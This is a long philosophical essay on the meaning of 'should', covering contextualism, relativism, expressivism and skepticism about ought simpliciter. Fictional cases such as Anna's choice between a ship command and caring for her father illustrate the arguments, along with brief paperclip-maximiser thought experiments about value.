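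Answers like these can be evidence of what a word means even when they are factually wrong. Khoo and Knobe illustrate this with the word "here". One person says, "The speed of light here is 186,000 miles per second", and a person somewhere else says, "The speed of light here is not 186,000 miles per second." If participants say that both could be correct, they are wrong about physics, but their answers are good evidence that "here" refers to different places for different speakers. Similarly, the experiments can show how people understand the word being tested, provided that the answers come from their grasp of it and not from politeness or from doubts about what a Pentar means. The experiments can't show whether morality is relative, since all the participants may be mistaken about that.

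The results make the second premise much less certain. But they don't show that "should" refers to each speaker's own standard, because many participants thought that someone had to be wrong even when the people disagreeing came from different cultures.

### One claim that is true for Viktor and false for Carla

If people can disagree when neither has to be wrong, a contextualist still has to explain what their disagreement consists in. Finlay thinks there are now too many candidate explanations.

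Truth relativists, of whom John MacFarlane is the best known, reject contextualism and think that Viktor and Carla do disagree. On their view, Viktor asserts that Anna should have a child, and Carla denies the same claim. The claim doesn't include a standard, but it is true or false only relative to the standard of whoever is assessing it. It is true by Viktor's standard and false by Carla's, so she can say "No" and "That's false" and mean exactly what she seems to mean.

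Niko Kolodny and MacFarlane defend a theory of this kind using cases in which people have different information. Finlay (2014), in *The Pragmatics of Normative Disagreement*, gives a variation on their main example. A kidnapper forces a woman to choose one of two six-chambered revolvers, aim it at her own head and fire once. She knows that the left one holds one round and the right one holds three, so she has a 5/6 chance of surviving with the left and a 1/2 chance with the right. She concludes, "I ought to use the left one." But a fellow prisoner knows that five people have already fired the left revolver and survived, and that nobody spun the cylinder in between. The bullet must be in the next chamber, so he whispers, "No, you ought to use the right one."

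The woman and the prisoner both want her to live, so they share a standard, and each is right given what he or she knows. Neither is talking about what would be best given all the facts, since the prisoner knows that the right revolver has an even chance of killing her too. Finlay concludes that everyone, including philosophers who believe in a single moral standard, has to explain how two people can seem to disagree when both are right. He also notes that the prisoner seems to disagree with the woman, but she doesn't seem to disagree with him. If disagreement consisted only in making claims that can't both be true, it would have to be mutual.

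Truth relativists say that the woman's claim is true relative to her information and false relative to the prisoner's. Suppose she fires the left revolver and survives by luck. A detective who has learned everything the prisoner knew visits her in hospital and says, "You were right. You ought to have used the left one." Yet her claim was false relative to the detective's own information. Truth relativists can reply that people may assess a claim relative to someone else's information, and that the detective is using the woman's. But then they also have to explain why the prisoner doesn't do the same. The obvious explanation, which contextualists can also give, is that the prisoner is trying to help her choose, while the detective is trying to comfort her.

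Finlay has a further objection to the simplest versions, on which truth also varies with time. In his example, the kidnapper makes the woman play again a week later with the revolvers' positions reversed, and another prisoner tells her to use the left one. According to such a theory, the prisoner accepts the same claim that she made the week before. But nobody would say he agrees with what she said then, because he is talking about a different occasion. So accepting the same claim isn't enough for agreement, and rejecting it may not be enough for disagreement.

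Truth relativism is a very good description of how Viktor and Carla talk, but a weaker explanation of why they bother to argue. If Carla accepted the theory, she would have to admit that Viktor's claim is true by his standard and hers by her own, and that neither has made a mistake.

### A clash over what Anna does

Charles Stevenson distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. On this view, Viktor and Carla disagree in attitude because he favours Anna's having a child and she opposes it. They can't both get their way, even if all their beliefs are true. Carla would then be saying "No" to Viktor for much the same reason that Sally says it to Cody about the coffee.

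As an early expressivist, Stevenson explained moral words by the attitudes they express, not by any facts they describe. His idea needs some refinement, because people's attitudes don't always match their moral claims. A politician may sincerely say that her opponent should tell the truth while hoping that he lies and loses the election. The kidnapper might also gloat as the police take her away, "You were wrong, you ought to have used the right one." She disagrees with the woman but doesn't wish the woman had escaped harm.

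Allan Gibbard explains the disagreement in terms of plans instead. When Carla says that Anna shouldn't have a child, she expresses a plan for what to do if she is ever in Anna's position. Finlay asks whether being in Anna's position includes having Anna's goals. If it does, Viktor has to plan for being someone who would rather have a command than a child, and it is unclear why he and Carla would plan differently. If it doesn't, their plans conflict, but Gibbard's account no longer explains the kidnapper's remark, because with her own goals the kidnapper would have no reason to plan on surviving.

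Differences in information also cause a problem. The woman plans to fire the left revolver if she knows only how many rounds each one holds. The prisoner plans to fire the right one if he also knows about the five earlier shots. One sensible person could have both plans, so the plans don't conflict, even though the prisoner clearly seemed to disagree with the woman. Gibbard accepts this and denies that the two really disagree.

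Finlay prefers to say that the kidnapper's remark indicates what she would prefer if she shared the woman's wish to survive. Given what the kidnapper knows, she would then prefer the woman to use the right revolver. That preference conflicts with the one the woman expressed, since she can't fire only the left revolver and also fire only the right one. The suggestion fits the common phrase "If I were you", but it makes explaining disagreement by attitudes less simple than Stevenson's example suggested.

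### What "that's false" refers to

*Metaethical Contextualism Defended* (Björnsson and Finlay 2010) combines the view that "should" refers to a standard with the view that moral disagreement can be a clash of attitudes. Viktor strictly says that, by his standard, Anna should have a child. But anyone who accepts a moral standard generally wants people to live up to it, so his sentence also conveys that he is for her having a child. Carla's conveys that she is against it. Björnsson and Finlay call this view "quasi-expressivist" because the attitude comes from how people use moral sentences, not from what the sentences mean.

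That explains "No", but Carla could also say, "That's false." If Viktor's claim is about his own standard, it may well be true, and she may know it. Björnsson and Finlay answer that people don't always apply "true" and "false" to what a speaker strictly said. If someone says, "I was told that Sally stole the money", the natural reply is "Yes, that's true, she did", which is about what Sally did, not what the speaker was told. If someone says, "I can't believe how healthy John looks", the listener can reply, "No, neither can I."

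In such cases, the listener assesses whatever matters to the conversation. Carla cares about what Anna does, not whether a child would satisfy Viktor's standard, so she assesses what Viktor's sentence would mean if it referred to her own standard. By that standard, it is false that Anna should have a child. Viktor can do the same with Carla's reply, and neither misunderstands the other as long as both know that each is advocating a standard.

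Björnsson and Finlay apply this to Huckleberry Finn, who believes that he ought to report Jim, a runaway slave. Readers think he is wrong, although the code he grew up with requires him to report Jim. Mark Schroeder pointed out that this inference seems valid: Huck believed that he ought to report Jim; it isn't true that he ought to; so he believed something untrue. According to contextualism, however, "ought" refers to Huck's standard in the first premise and to ours in the second, so the conclusion shouldn't follow. Björnsson and Finlay reply that when we call Huck's belief untrue, we are assessing the related claim about our standard, which is the one that matters to us.

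Brian Weatherson raised a similar difficulty about knowledge. We say that Huck believed he ought to report Jim, but we wouldn't normally say that he knew it, even if he had good grounds and applied his code correctly. Björnsson and Finlay think this is because to credit someone with knowledge is partly to endorse it. A speaker with no interest in endorsing anything, such as someone retelling the plot, could say that Huck knew he ought to report Jim, but that his humanity weakened his will.

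McKenna (2014), in *Disagreeing about 'ought'*, objects that the two parts of the account don't fit together. Suppose Frank says "I love haggis" and Stephen answers "No way! Haggis is disgusting." Their attitudes clash, and the reply is natural. But it would be bizarre for Stephen to say, "What you said is false. Haggis is disgusting." So a clash of attitudes lets people say "No" but not "What you said is false", yet Carla can say the second to Viktor. McKenna makes the point about people with different information and thinks it carries over to people with different standards.

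Björnsson and Finlay have a separate explanation for "false", so the objection isn't decisive by itself. McKenna grants that this gives Carla a claim to assess, but replies that the claim isn't what they say she and Viktor are disagreeing about. One might accept that and see no harm in explaining the two kinds of remark differently.

Another example is a stronger objection to the second explanation, and Finlay now accepts the objection. Suppose two people are choosing a restaurant, and one says, "I prefer that we have Mexican for dinner." The other can't reply "That's false" to mean that she doesn't prefer it. Yet her own preference matters to her in the conversation, and the same sentence would be about that preference if she said it. If listeners could reinterpret "should" in this way, they ought to be able to reinterpret "I prefer" as well.

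### A dispute about the word

Astronomers who argued about whether Pluto was a planet agreed about its size and orbit but disagreed about how to use the word "planet". They seldom had to talk about the word itself. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation, and they think many moral disputes are like it. On this view, Viktor and Carla use "should" for different standards, and each is pressing the other to use it differently. The argument matters because people connect the word with decisions. If Viktor can get everyone at the table to use "should" for whatever carries on the family, Anna will come under pressure to carry it on.

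This also explains why Carla can say "That's false", since people say it in arguments about Pluto. *Metalinguistic negotiations in moral disagreement* (Bolinger, 2020) argues that disputes about "ought" between people who aren't cooperating are best understood in this way, whatever one's theory of the word's meaning. Part of Bolinger's evidence is that speakers in such disputes often stress words in ways that usually indicate an objection to something other than a claim's content. Khoo and Knobe's own theory similarly locates the disagreement in incompatible proposals about how to change the conversation's context.

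Sodoma (2021), in *Moral Relativism, Metalinguistic Negotiation, and the Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, argues that metalinguistic negotiation also explains better than rival accounts how moral disputes between communities can give people a reason to reconsider. If five friends split a restaurant bill and one works out $43 each while another works out $45, both have a reason to check their sums. They have no such reason to reconsider if one likes liquorice and the other doesn't. Moral disagreement seems closer to the first case, even between members of different communities. Relativists have trouble explaining this if they think that neither side has made a mistake.

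Finlay agrees that people often argue about how to use moral words, but he doesn't think this is the disagreement in question. Viktor and Carla are arguing about Anna's life, and it would be strange to say they are arguing about English. They can also disagree without talking to each other. If Viktor tells a neighbour that Anna should have a child, and Carla tells the ship's cook that Anna shouldn't, they disagree, although they share no conversation whose standard they could be trying to set. They would disagree even if neither of them ever told anyone what they thought.

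A person may have other reasons for wanting someone to use a particular standard. In one of Finlay's examples, two people oppose a politician who says that the country ought to deport migrants. One wants him to keep saying this because it will lose him votes, and the other wants him to stop because it stirs up hatred. They disagree about how he should talk, but not about whether the country ought to deport anyone.

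Defenders can say that the dispute is over which standard the word ought to express. But that "ought" presumably refers to a standard too, and Viktor and Carla may use different standards here as well. If their second dispute is also about a word, there will be a third, and if it is a clash of attitudes, we could have explained the first dispute that way too.

### Agreeing by different standards

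Finlay's other argument begins with agreement, which philosophers have discussed much less. Suppose the ship's owner tells Anna to falsify a safety record. Viktor and Carla both say she should refuse, Viktor because a scandal would disgrace the family and Carla because the crew trust her. They seem to agree about what Anna should do. Yet on a contextualist theory they have made different claims, and either could be true while the other was false. So contextualism appears to imply that they don't agree, just as it appears to imply that people who use different standards don't disagree.

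Shared attitudes can explain why Viktor and Carla agree, since both are in favour of Anna's refusing. Treating disagreement as a dispute about the word can't explain their agreement, because they still want to use "should" for different standards. Finlay therefore concludes that people who use different standards disagree about what someone should do when their attitudes towards her doing it conflict, and agree when their attitudes coincide. This holds whether they speak to each other, to other people or to nobody.

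He still has to explain why speakers say "That's false". He now mainly suggests that most of them don't realise that "should" refers to a standard. They think they are accepting and rejecting a single claim, and they choose their words accordingly. No one makes this mistake with "I prefer", because everybody knows whom "I" refers to. It is easy to make with "should", because the standard often goes unstated (claims about what people ought to do "don't wear subscripts in public", as Finlay remarks) and because many moral disputes really are about a single claim, such as what the parish's code requires.

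This explanation fits the experiments fairly well. If nobody noticed the standards, participants should have said that one speaker had to be wrong, however different the speakers were. If everyone noticed them, very few should have said so. The answers fell in between, and Finlay suggests that people are aware of the relativity to different degrees. But he could have said something similar about almost any pattern of answers, so the fit is weaker evidence for his view than it seems. The explanation also assumes that ordinary speakers are partly wrong about how one of their most common words works. Philosophers who believe in a single standard don't need that assumption, though they do have to explain the revolver case, which involves no difference in standards.

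Having Viktor and Carla name their standards tests this view. If Viktor says that Anna should have a child by the standard of carrying on the family, Carla can't sensibly answer "That's false, because by the standard of friendship she shouldn't." She could have said this before he named his standard, as Finlay's explanation predicts. She also has no reason to begin with "No" unless she doubts that a child would carry on the family. But if she suspects that Viktor plans to phone Anna that evening and press her to leave the ship, she will still want to stop him, and she can say so. As with Anna's advice to Carla about charity, restating the claims removes the urging, so Viktor and Carla would each have to add it separately.

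## Does any question remain once every condition is stated?

Suppose that Viktor has a stroke and can no longer live alone. Anna once promised her mother that she would look after him, and in the same week the company offers her the command she has always wanted. She restates every "should" she hears:

- If she takes the command, she will achieve her main goal.
- If she goes home, she will keep her promise, as morality requires (let us say that it does).
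- If she goes home, she will also comply with the parish's code, by which children nurse their parents.
- If she turns the command down, she will break a custom of the company, whose officers never refuse a ship.

Anna believes all four statements and knows of nothing to add. She then asks which of them she should act on.

### Looking for a standard to choose between standards

Restating this question requires naming a standard, and Anna already has the answer for every standard on her list. She should act on her goals if the standard is her own goals, and do what is moral if the standard is morality.

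She could try a standard that combines the others. Suppose the command scores 10 for her goals and 0 for her promise, while going home scores 2 for her goals and 10 for her promise. If w is the weight she gives her goals, and 1 − w the weight she gives her promise, the totals are:

- taking the command: 10w
- going home: 2w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 8w

The command wins if w is greater than 10/18, or about 0.56. So two people who take the same things into account, but use weights of 0.5 and 0.6, will give Anna opposite advice. If she asks which weight she should use, she needs another standard.

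Baker's *Skepticism about Ought Simpliciter* presents an argument by David Copp that uses this regress against the idea of a supreme standard. If a standard S is more important than all the others, it must be so according to some standard R. If R is S itself, then S is supreme only according to itself, and self-interest is also supreme according to itself. If R is a different standard, its ranking counts only if R is the most important standard, in which case S is not.

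Baker thinks this is too quick, because S's supremacy could be a basic, unexplained fact. Philosophers who already believe in unexplained facts about reasons can accept this one without assuming much more. Brown (2023), in *On Scepticism About Ought Simpliciter*, mentions another reply, that R might justify S without competing with it, since S is for choosing actions and R is for choosing standards. But then R needs a justification too, and so on without end, though some philosophers doubt that this is a problem. Both replies allow for a supreme standard, but neither would help Anna find out which one it is.

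Part of Anna's trouble may be that she is asking more than one question. In *The Aim(s) of Practical Deliberation* (2019), the moral philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell doubts that "What ought I to do?" has one fixed meaning when people ask themselves that question. Anna may want to know what she has most reason to do, or only what she must do to be minimally decent. Deciding which question she means would help, but she would still have to ask what counts as a reason, or as decent.

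### A correct standard for a word that varies

Worsnip explains in *‘Ought’-Contextualism Beyond the Parochial* why contextualism doesn't imply that no standard is correct. "You ought to pass the bread basket only to the right" is normally about table manners, but in an odd conversation it could be a moral claim. Worsnip thinks almost everyone can accept that "ought" varies to this extent, including people who believe in a single true morality.

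They object to what Worsnip calls parochial contextualism, the view that the relevant standards are always ones that the speaker or others nearby accept. Worsnip contrasts this with aspirational contextualism, the view that context determines which standards are relevant, but only from among those that are correct whatever anyone thinks of them. The relevant standard may be the correct one for self-interest in one conversation and the correct one for morality in another. Worsnip himself takes a compromise view, that the speaker's intentions determine whether a claim is about locally accepted standards or correct ones.

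"Should" can refer to different standards on different occasions even if one standard is correct, just as "here" refers to different places even though one place is the highest on Earth. So Anna can complete her claim by adding "by the correct standard, whatever that is", though facts about English don't settle whether such a standard exists.

### Moore's question and Parfit's hotel

G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that nobody can define "good" in terms of natural facts, such as facts about pleasure or desire. His argument also applies to "should". Suppose "Anna should take the command" meant "taking the command would do most to achieve Anna's goals". Then it would be silly for her to ask, "I know it would do most to achieve my goals, but should I take it?", just as it is silly to ask whether a bachelor is married. Her question isn't silly, so the definition is wrong. Moore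 expected the same result for any other definition.

The usual reply is that someone can know there is water in her glass and still sensibly wonder whether it is H₂O, although water is H₂O. An open question shows at most that two expressions differ in meaning, and they may still refer to the same thing. A contextualist can reply instead that when Anna names a standard and adds "but should I?", her listeners assume she has moved to a different standard, since otherwise she would have no reason to ask. On this view, the question will seem open after any definition, whether or not there is a fact that all the definitions leave out.

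Derek Parfit thought the question concerned facts as well as meanings. In *On What Matters* (2011), he imagines that you are in a burning hotel, want to live, and can save your life only by jumping into a canal. According to Parfit, the facts about what you want and how you can get it are not normative, and it is a further fact that you ought to jump. He denied that a normative fact could turn out to be the same as a non-normative one, as heat turned out to be the motion of molecules, because he thought they were too different in kind. If he is right, Anna's list leaves out the only thing she wanted to know. Adding "by standard G, going home ranks higher" wouldn't help, since that is just a fact about G.

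Parfit also argued that a person's wants can't be what gives her reasons. In *Reasons and Persons*, he describes a man who cares about his future in the usual way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday, although he knows he will hate it when Tuesday comes. Parfit thinks this man is plainly irrational. Someone who ties reasons to wants can answer that his choice goes against what he will want on Tuesday. That explains why we think he is making a mistake, but it relies on his later wants, to which he is now indifferent.

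Critics often feel that Parfit is reporting a conviction they don't share, but there is also a difficulty for people who do share it. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson’s Good as Usual*, grants for the sake of argument that there are mind-independent truths about what we ought to do, and that we know many of them. He argues that this knowledge still doesn't settle what to do. Anna might learn that she ought to go home and still wonder whether to go. If that question is open too, Parfit's further fact doesn't settle what to do any more than the facts about means and wants did.

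### The "should" that a program acts on

Will Sawin, in *What is/are the definition(s) of “Should”?*, looks for what is left over in the way an agent works. He imagines an artificial intelligence that stores its beliefs as sentences and has separate pieces of code for each of these steps:

1. It turns a camera image into "there is a red apple in front of me".
2. It turns that into a prediction, "the apple will stay there until someone moves it".
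3. It turns its beliefs into "I should tell the scientists about the apple".
4. It turns that sentence into an action, and tells them.

We could define this machine's "should" by the code in step 3, which produces "should" sentences, or by the code in step 4, which acts on them. Sawin thinks the second definition gives us the word we argue about, and that nobody can reduce it to the first.

Sawin's argument relies on the principle that defining a new word shouldn't let us draw any new conclusions except ones that contain the word. Suppose we stipulate that "I should do X" means "X makes the most paperclips". The machine learns that bending a certain wire makes the most paperclips, concludes by our definition that it should bend the wire, and bends it. We would have caused an action just by defining a word. Sawin concludes that the rule in step 3 is an assumption, which can be wrong in a way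 that a stipulation can't.

He adds that definitions ought to be simple. The code that produces "should" sentences has to contain everything the agent values, while the code that acts on them can be very short. When a reader asked him to explain this "should" without using the word, he compared it to "return" in a computer program. A function that squares a number might calculate y = x × x and end with "return y". That line adds no information about y, but without it the function would have no output. He also cited Lewis Carroll's story about a tortoise who accepts "A" and "if A, then B" but won't conclude B. Achilles keeps adding premises to the effect that the tortoise must conclude B, and the tortoise accepts each one but still doesn't conclude it.

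This explains very well why Anna still has a question when the list is complete. She has to make a decision, and adding another sentence to the list doesn't make it for her. It is less clear that Sawin has found a fact about what she should do. A machine that makes paperclips acts on its own "should" sentences just as efficiently, so the definition by step 4 fits both Anna and the machine and doesn't favour either. One reader asked Sawin to write the definition down, and doubted that the code that uses "should" is simple and the same in every agent. In humans that code isn't even reliable, since Anna can conclude that she should get up and then stay in bed.

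### Morality and etiquette again

Foot would say Anna's list is complete. By her test, the rules of morality and etiquette both apply to people who don't care about them, so people who think only morality gives everyone a reason to act need an argument, and she didn't find one. A man who rejects morality because he sees no reason to obey it may be a villain, but he isn't inconsistent. He needn't be irrational either, because Foot thought people act irrationally when they in some way defeat their own purposes, and wicked people often achieve theirs. She suspected that we feel we "have to" be moral because our parents and teachers were so strict about it.

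The "ought" in Anna's question is the "free and unsubscripted" one that Foot discussed in a 1977 footnote, which Baker quotes. Foot remarked there that she had never found anyone who could explain its use.

Foot didn't think her view made morality fragile. The people of besieged Leningrad defended their city because they were devoted to it. Reason didn't require this devotion, but that didn't weaken them. She suggested that people who care about justice could likewise regard themselves as volunteers. This is attractive, but it applies only to people who have volunteered, and most of us think Anna's promise would count even if she stopped caring about it. Foot later gave up her view and argued in *Natural Goodness* (2001) that a person who disregards moral considerations is reasoning badly.

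J. L. Mackie took it more seriously that moral requirements seem to apply to everyone. In *Ethics* (1977), he argued that people who make ordinary moral claims are asserting that some actions are required of people whatever they want. He thought no actions are required in this way, so he concluded that these claims are false, a view called the error theory. His best-known argument is that such requirements would be "queer", because a fact that could by itself direct anyone who knew about it would be unlike anything else in the universe, and we would need a special faculty to detect it. He also pointed out that people's moral codes tend to follow their ways of life, which is easier to explain if the codes come from the ways of life than if people are perceiving the same truths more or less clearly.

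Mackie and Foot would therefore give Anna much the same practical advice, but they disagree about whether the moral claims she and her neighbours have been making are false. Mackie's theory depends on a claim about what ordinary speakers mean. The experiments on moral disagreement make that claim doubtful, because many people don't think a single standard determines whether moral claims are true.

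### Ought simpliciter

Anna seems to be asking about what philosophers call "ought simpliciter", an "ought" that is relative to no particular standard and settles what to do. Evan Tiffany argued in 2007 that there probably isn't one. People justify what they do by citing desires, laws, customs, beauty and the interests of others. Psychology can study how somebody combines these, but she can answer how she *should* combine them only from some point of view, and there are many. Tiffany thinks a person can still support morality wholeheartedly, just as a fan of the Vancouver Canucks can support them against the Toronto Maple Leafs without believing that any deep truth favours his team. Tiffany calls this an existential choice.

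Baker agrees but argues for a stronger conclusion, that philosophers haven't explained what "ought simpliciter" means. He uses the story of Gyges, whose ring of invisibility lets him safely murder the king and take the throne. Given his self-interest, he ought to do it, but morally he ought not to. If we add that he ought simpliciter not to, Gyges has three verdicts instead of two. The third helps only if it outranks the others, and Baker asks what it means to outrank them. Philosophers say that it has "force" or "authority", or that it is what Gyges *really* ought to do. Baker replies that these are metaphors or mere emphasis.

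He considers several attempts to do better and finds a problem with each. Saying that ought simpliciter takes everything into account doesn't single it out, because a rival standard could give the same considerations different weights, as with Anna's 0.5 and 0.6. Adding that it weighs them as they ought to be weighed uses the word we were explaining. If we say that people who ignore it are irrational, we have to explain why that is worse than being immoral, as people who ignore morality are, or rude, as people who ignore etiquette are. Finally, the absurdity of asking "why should I do what I should do?" doesn't show that nobody can sensibly question ought simpliciter, because a moral fanatic can sensibly say that he knows what he ought simpliciter to do and wants a *moral* reason to do it.

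In each case, Baker finds that the explanation is either circular or about something other than the special "ought". If the special "ought" is just the one that causes people to act, Gyges could have settled what he ought to do by wanting something strongly enough.

One proposal avoids the circularity. It holds that there is a single pool of reasons, and that the moral "ought" is based on some of them, the prudential "ought" on others, and ought simpliciter on all of them. Baker asks whether rules of etiquette contribute reasons to the pool. If they don't, the proposal hasn't explained why ought simpliciter outranks etiquette. If they do, other social codes presumably do too, including the Mafia's code of silence. Then even a mafioso who has come to hate the Mafia has a genuine reason to torture an informer, namely that it would frighten others into silence. Baker considers this implication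 unacceptable.

One could object that "good" is just as hard to define. Baker answers that "good" is an everyday word, which people understand without a definition, while "ought simpliciter" is a technical term whose inventors have to explain it. That is a fair reply about the word "simpliciter", but Broome's cheese taster used what sounds like everyday language when he asked whether he *really* ought to try the cheese.

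Brown defends ought simpliciter by questioning whether moral and prudential oughts conflict without it. "Morally, Gyges ought not to kill the king" and "prudentially, he ought to" can both be true. They conflict only if accepting each of them commits Gyges to acting on it, and Brown thinks only a judgement about ought simpliciter carries that commitment. On this view, Anna can accept everything on her list without being committed to acting on any of it. She still feels torn because the promise and the command both give her reasons, but she is weighing them within one point of view, as she might weigh two promises.

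Brown also explains the term without a metaphor. We have a concept whose role is to take us non-arbitrarily from deliberation to an intention. This role determines what the concept is about, which is whatever makes it appropriate to form the intention. On this account, saying that Anna *morally* ought to go home means that going home would be what she ought simpliciter to do if only moral considerations were in play.

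This improves on "force", but a sceptic will ask what standard makes an intention "appropriate". More than one concept might also fit the role. *Fragmentation of Authoritative Normativity* (McPherson and Plunkett 2024) makes an initial case that several candidates for a concept of authority are equally good, and that the norms they pick out conflict. *The Normative Pluriverse* (Eklund 2020) points out that if many properties determine what we should do, and they support different actions, we still have not settled what to do.

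Sceptics also have trouble saying which standards provide reasons. Spencer Case argues that if every coherent standard does, pluralism collapses into the view that either nobody has reasons or reasons depend on the individual. Anyone who admits only some standards, such as morality and prudence but not the Mafia's code, has to justify the selection, and whatever justifies it looks very much like a supreme standard again.

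### Standards built into agency

Christine Korsgaard hopes to stop the regress with a standard that nobody can decline. A house is, among other things, a shelter, so if a builder leaves gaps in the roof, he has built a bad house. We don't need an outside standard to say so, because he was trying to build a house. Korsgaard thinks actions have a built-in standard too, a view philosophers call constitutivism. To act rather than be driven by impulse, a person has to unify herself under principles she can endorse. If Anna asks why she should live up to the standards of agency, the answer is that she is already trying to, because she is an agent and can't help acting. Korsgaard argues that these standards include valuing one's own humanity and then, because people can share reasons, everyone else's.

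David Enoch replied in 2006 with the "shmagent", a being much like an agent but without the aims supposedly built into agency. Suppose Anna is told that nothing she does without those aims counts as an "action". She can answer that she doesn't mind performing "shmactions" instead. The standards of agency don't bind her unless she has a reason to be an agent rather than a shmagent, and constitutivism can't assume that reason because it was supposed to explain where reasons come from.

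Defenders of constitutivism answer that she can't ask this from outside agency, because looking for a reason to be an agent is something that agents do. Enoch accepts that agency may be inescapable but denies that this gives it authority. A prisoner whose guards make him play chess can still wonder whether he has any reason to try to win.

Enoch's reply seems right about standards that a person could fail to meet. There may also be standards that nobody could fail to meet while acting, as Finlay claimed about taking the means to one's ends, but both of Anna's options would meet those. To tell her which to choose, Korsgaard needs the richer standards, such as valuing everyone's humanity, and it is much harder to believe that Gyges tries to do that whenever he acts.

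### Deciding instead of finding out

Allan Gibbard, in *Thinking How to Live* (2003), agrees with Sawin that Anna's question is about what to do, and concludes that it isn't a question about a fact. When she judges that she should go home, she settles on a plan and doesn't discover anything more about her situation. This view explains why no list of facts could answer her, without requiring any facts of the kind Mackie found queer.

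Any such view has to explain why "should" sentences work so much like statements of fact. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Debate*, objects to theories that treat moral sentences as commands that we can't say "if shut the door", whereas "if murder is wrong" makes perfect sense. Gibbard's answer is to describe a state of mind by the combinations of facts and plans that it rules out. In a simplified version, there are four:

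- Viktor will recover, and the plan is to go home.
- Viktor will recover, and the plan is to take the command.
- Viktor won't recover, and the plan is to go home.
- Viktor won't recover, and the plan is to take the command.

"If Viktor won't recover, Anna should go home" rules out the combination in which he won't recover and the plan is not to go home. "Viktor won't recover" rules out both combinations in which he does. That leaves only the combination in which he won't recover and the plan is to go home, so it follows that Anna should go home. The argument is valid even though its conclusion expresses a plan. Philosophers still argue about whether this explains what is wrong with someone who rules out every combination, or only gives us a way to write the problem down.

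The main objection for Anna's purposes is that she asked what she should do because she wanted to get her decision right, and Gibbard seems to tell her to decide. He can say that some plans are mistaken. If Caligula coherently plans to cause as much suffering as possible, Gibbard can say that he shouldn't. But Gibbard is then expressing his own plan for what to do in Caligula's place, and Caligula also has a plan for what to do in Gibbard's. People who expected "mistaken" to mean more than this will find that the theory keeps the word but leaves out what they cared about. Others will find that it describes Anna's predicament better than any rival theory does.

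### Authority and alienation

In several essays, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explores what seems to be missing from the view that what people should do depends on what they would care about after ideal reflection. He calls such views subjectivist and finds some of them plausible. He imagines that you and a paperclip-maximising machine reach an empty planet. You want to fill it with flourishing lives, the machine wants to fill it with paperclips, and neither of you will compromise. On a subjectivist view, you can fight for your values, but nothing apart from your own values makes you right and the machine wrong.

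Carlsmith then describes some bored men who beat up a homeless man for fun. Someone who came across them and said "Stop" would speak as if she had the authority to demand it, not just tell them that she disliked it or that they would regret it if they understood themselves better. Carlsmith draws on Stephen Darwall's work and on Hobbes's distinction between command and counsel. Bob might refuse a cancer treatment that he would choose if he thought more clearly. We can counsel him to have it, but it is his decision. So someone can make a serious mistake without giving anyone else the authority to command him.

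This is a problem for objective values as well. Suppose it were a fact about the universe that pleasure is the only good. The passer-by could tell the men that they were failing to maximise it, but that would just be more counsel. People could learn from a correct standard what they had got wrong, but we would still have to explain why it binds them. Carlsmith suggests that the authority might come partly from norms that agents with very different aims all have reason to commit to, because otherwise they would destroy what each of them cares about. He admits that this doesn't capture how the scene in the alley strikes him.

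He also asks whether you could be completely alienated from what you should do. Perhaps the correct standard requires as much helium as possible, and you could understand everything about helium and still see nothing in it. He compares three views:

| View | Does what you should do depend on your present values? | Would full understanding bring your values into line with it? | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
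| Externalist realism | No | No | Understanding what is good might leave you cold |
| Internalist realism | No | Yes | It is hard to see how facts could reshape anyone's motives |
| Internalist anti-realism | Yes | Yes | A paperclip maximiser should make paperclips |

The usual dividing line is between realism and anti-realism, but Carlsmith cares more about whether the wisest version of himself would endorse what he should do. Externalist realism doesn't guarantee that he would. One reader who is an externalist realist replied that he would treat his indifference to helium as a fault in his motives and try to correct it. Anna might do the same if she learned that she should go home but could never see why, though she would find it hard to tell this from simply obeying.

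### "Warranted by what?"

In June 2025, members of the Effective Altruism Forum debated whether morality is objective. Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger, opened for the realists, who hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. His main argument is that if all reasons come from what people care about, we can't call even foolish aims irrational, which he considers absurd. One of his examples is a person who wants to eat a car, knowing that it will be painful and that he won't enjoy any of it. Another is a four-year-old who will accept great agony later to have a triangular cookie. He responds to Mackie's complaint that moral facts would be queer by saying that the world is full of strange things, such as consciousness and the fact that there couldn't be a married bachelor.

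The car is a good example and bothers many people who aren't realists, but it concerns the man's own suffering. Bentham's Bulldog extends it to morality by arguing that if I have a reason to prevent my own suffering, then suffering is bad, and so I have a moral reason to prevent it. Gyges could accept that he has a reason to prevent his own suffering and still ask why anyone else's should matter to him.

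Chappell took the realist side too. He thinks some goals, such as promoting happiness, are more warranted than others, just as some beliefs are. Peter Wildeford asked what standard makes them more warranted. He said we ought to believe what is true in order to have an accurate picture of the world, which is itself a goal. He accepts that there are facts about which actions best satisfy a given set of values, but he doesn't see how there could be facts about which values to have unless we appeal to some higher set of values.

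Chappell answered that this confuses rationality with the rules of a game. If a demon will punish everyone unless you play chess badly, you have no good reason to play well, and losing on purpose isn't irrational. If the demon punishes you for believing what the evidence supports, you have an excellent reason to take a pill that stops you believing it, but the evidence still supports the belief. The examples show that chess and belief do differ, and that rewards can't change what the evidence supports. Wildeford could still say that evidence matters because we want accurate beliefs.

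Chappell said that he wonders about more than what meets his own standards, because the most important disagreement is about which standards are really warranted. Wildeford replied, "Really warranted by what?" Chappell also asked whether their own dispute had a right answer, or only an answer by each man's standards. Wildeford said that they could argue productively because they shared standards of evidence and consistency, which they were using to find out whether the thing Chappell believed in exists. That is a good answer to Chappell, who does share those standards. If someone who didn't care about evidence joined the discussion, Wildeford could appeal only to her other goals. Chappell could call her irrational, and she could ask him what was wrong with that.
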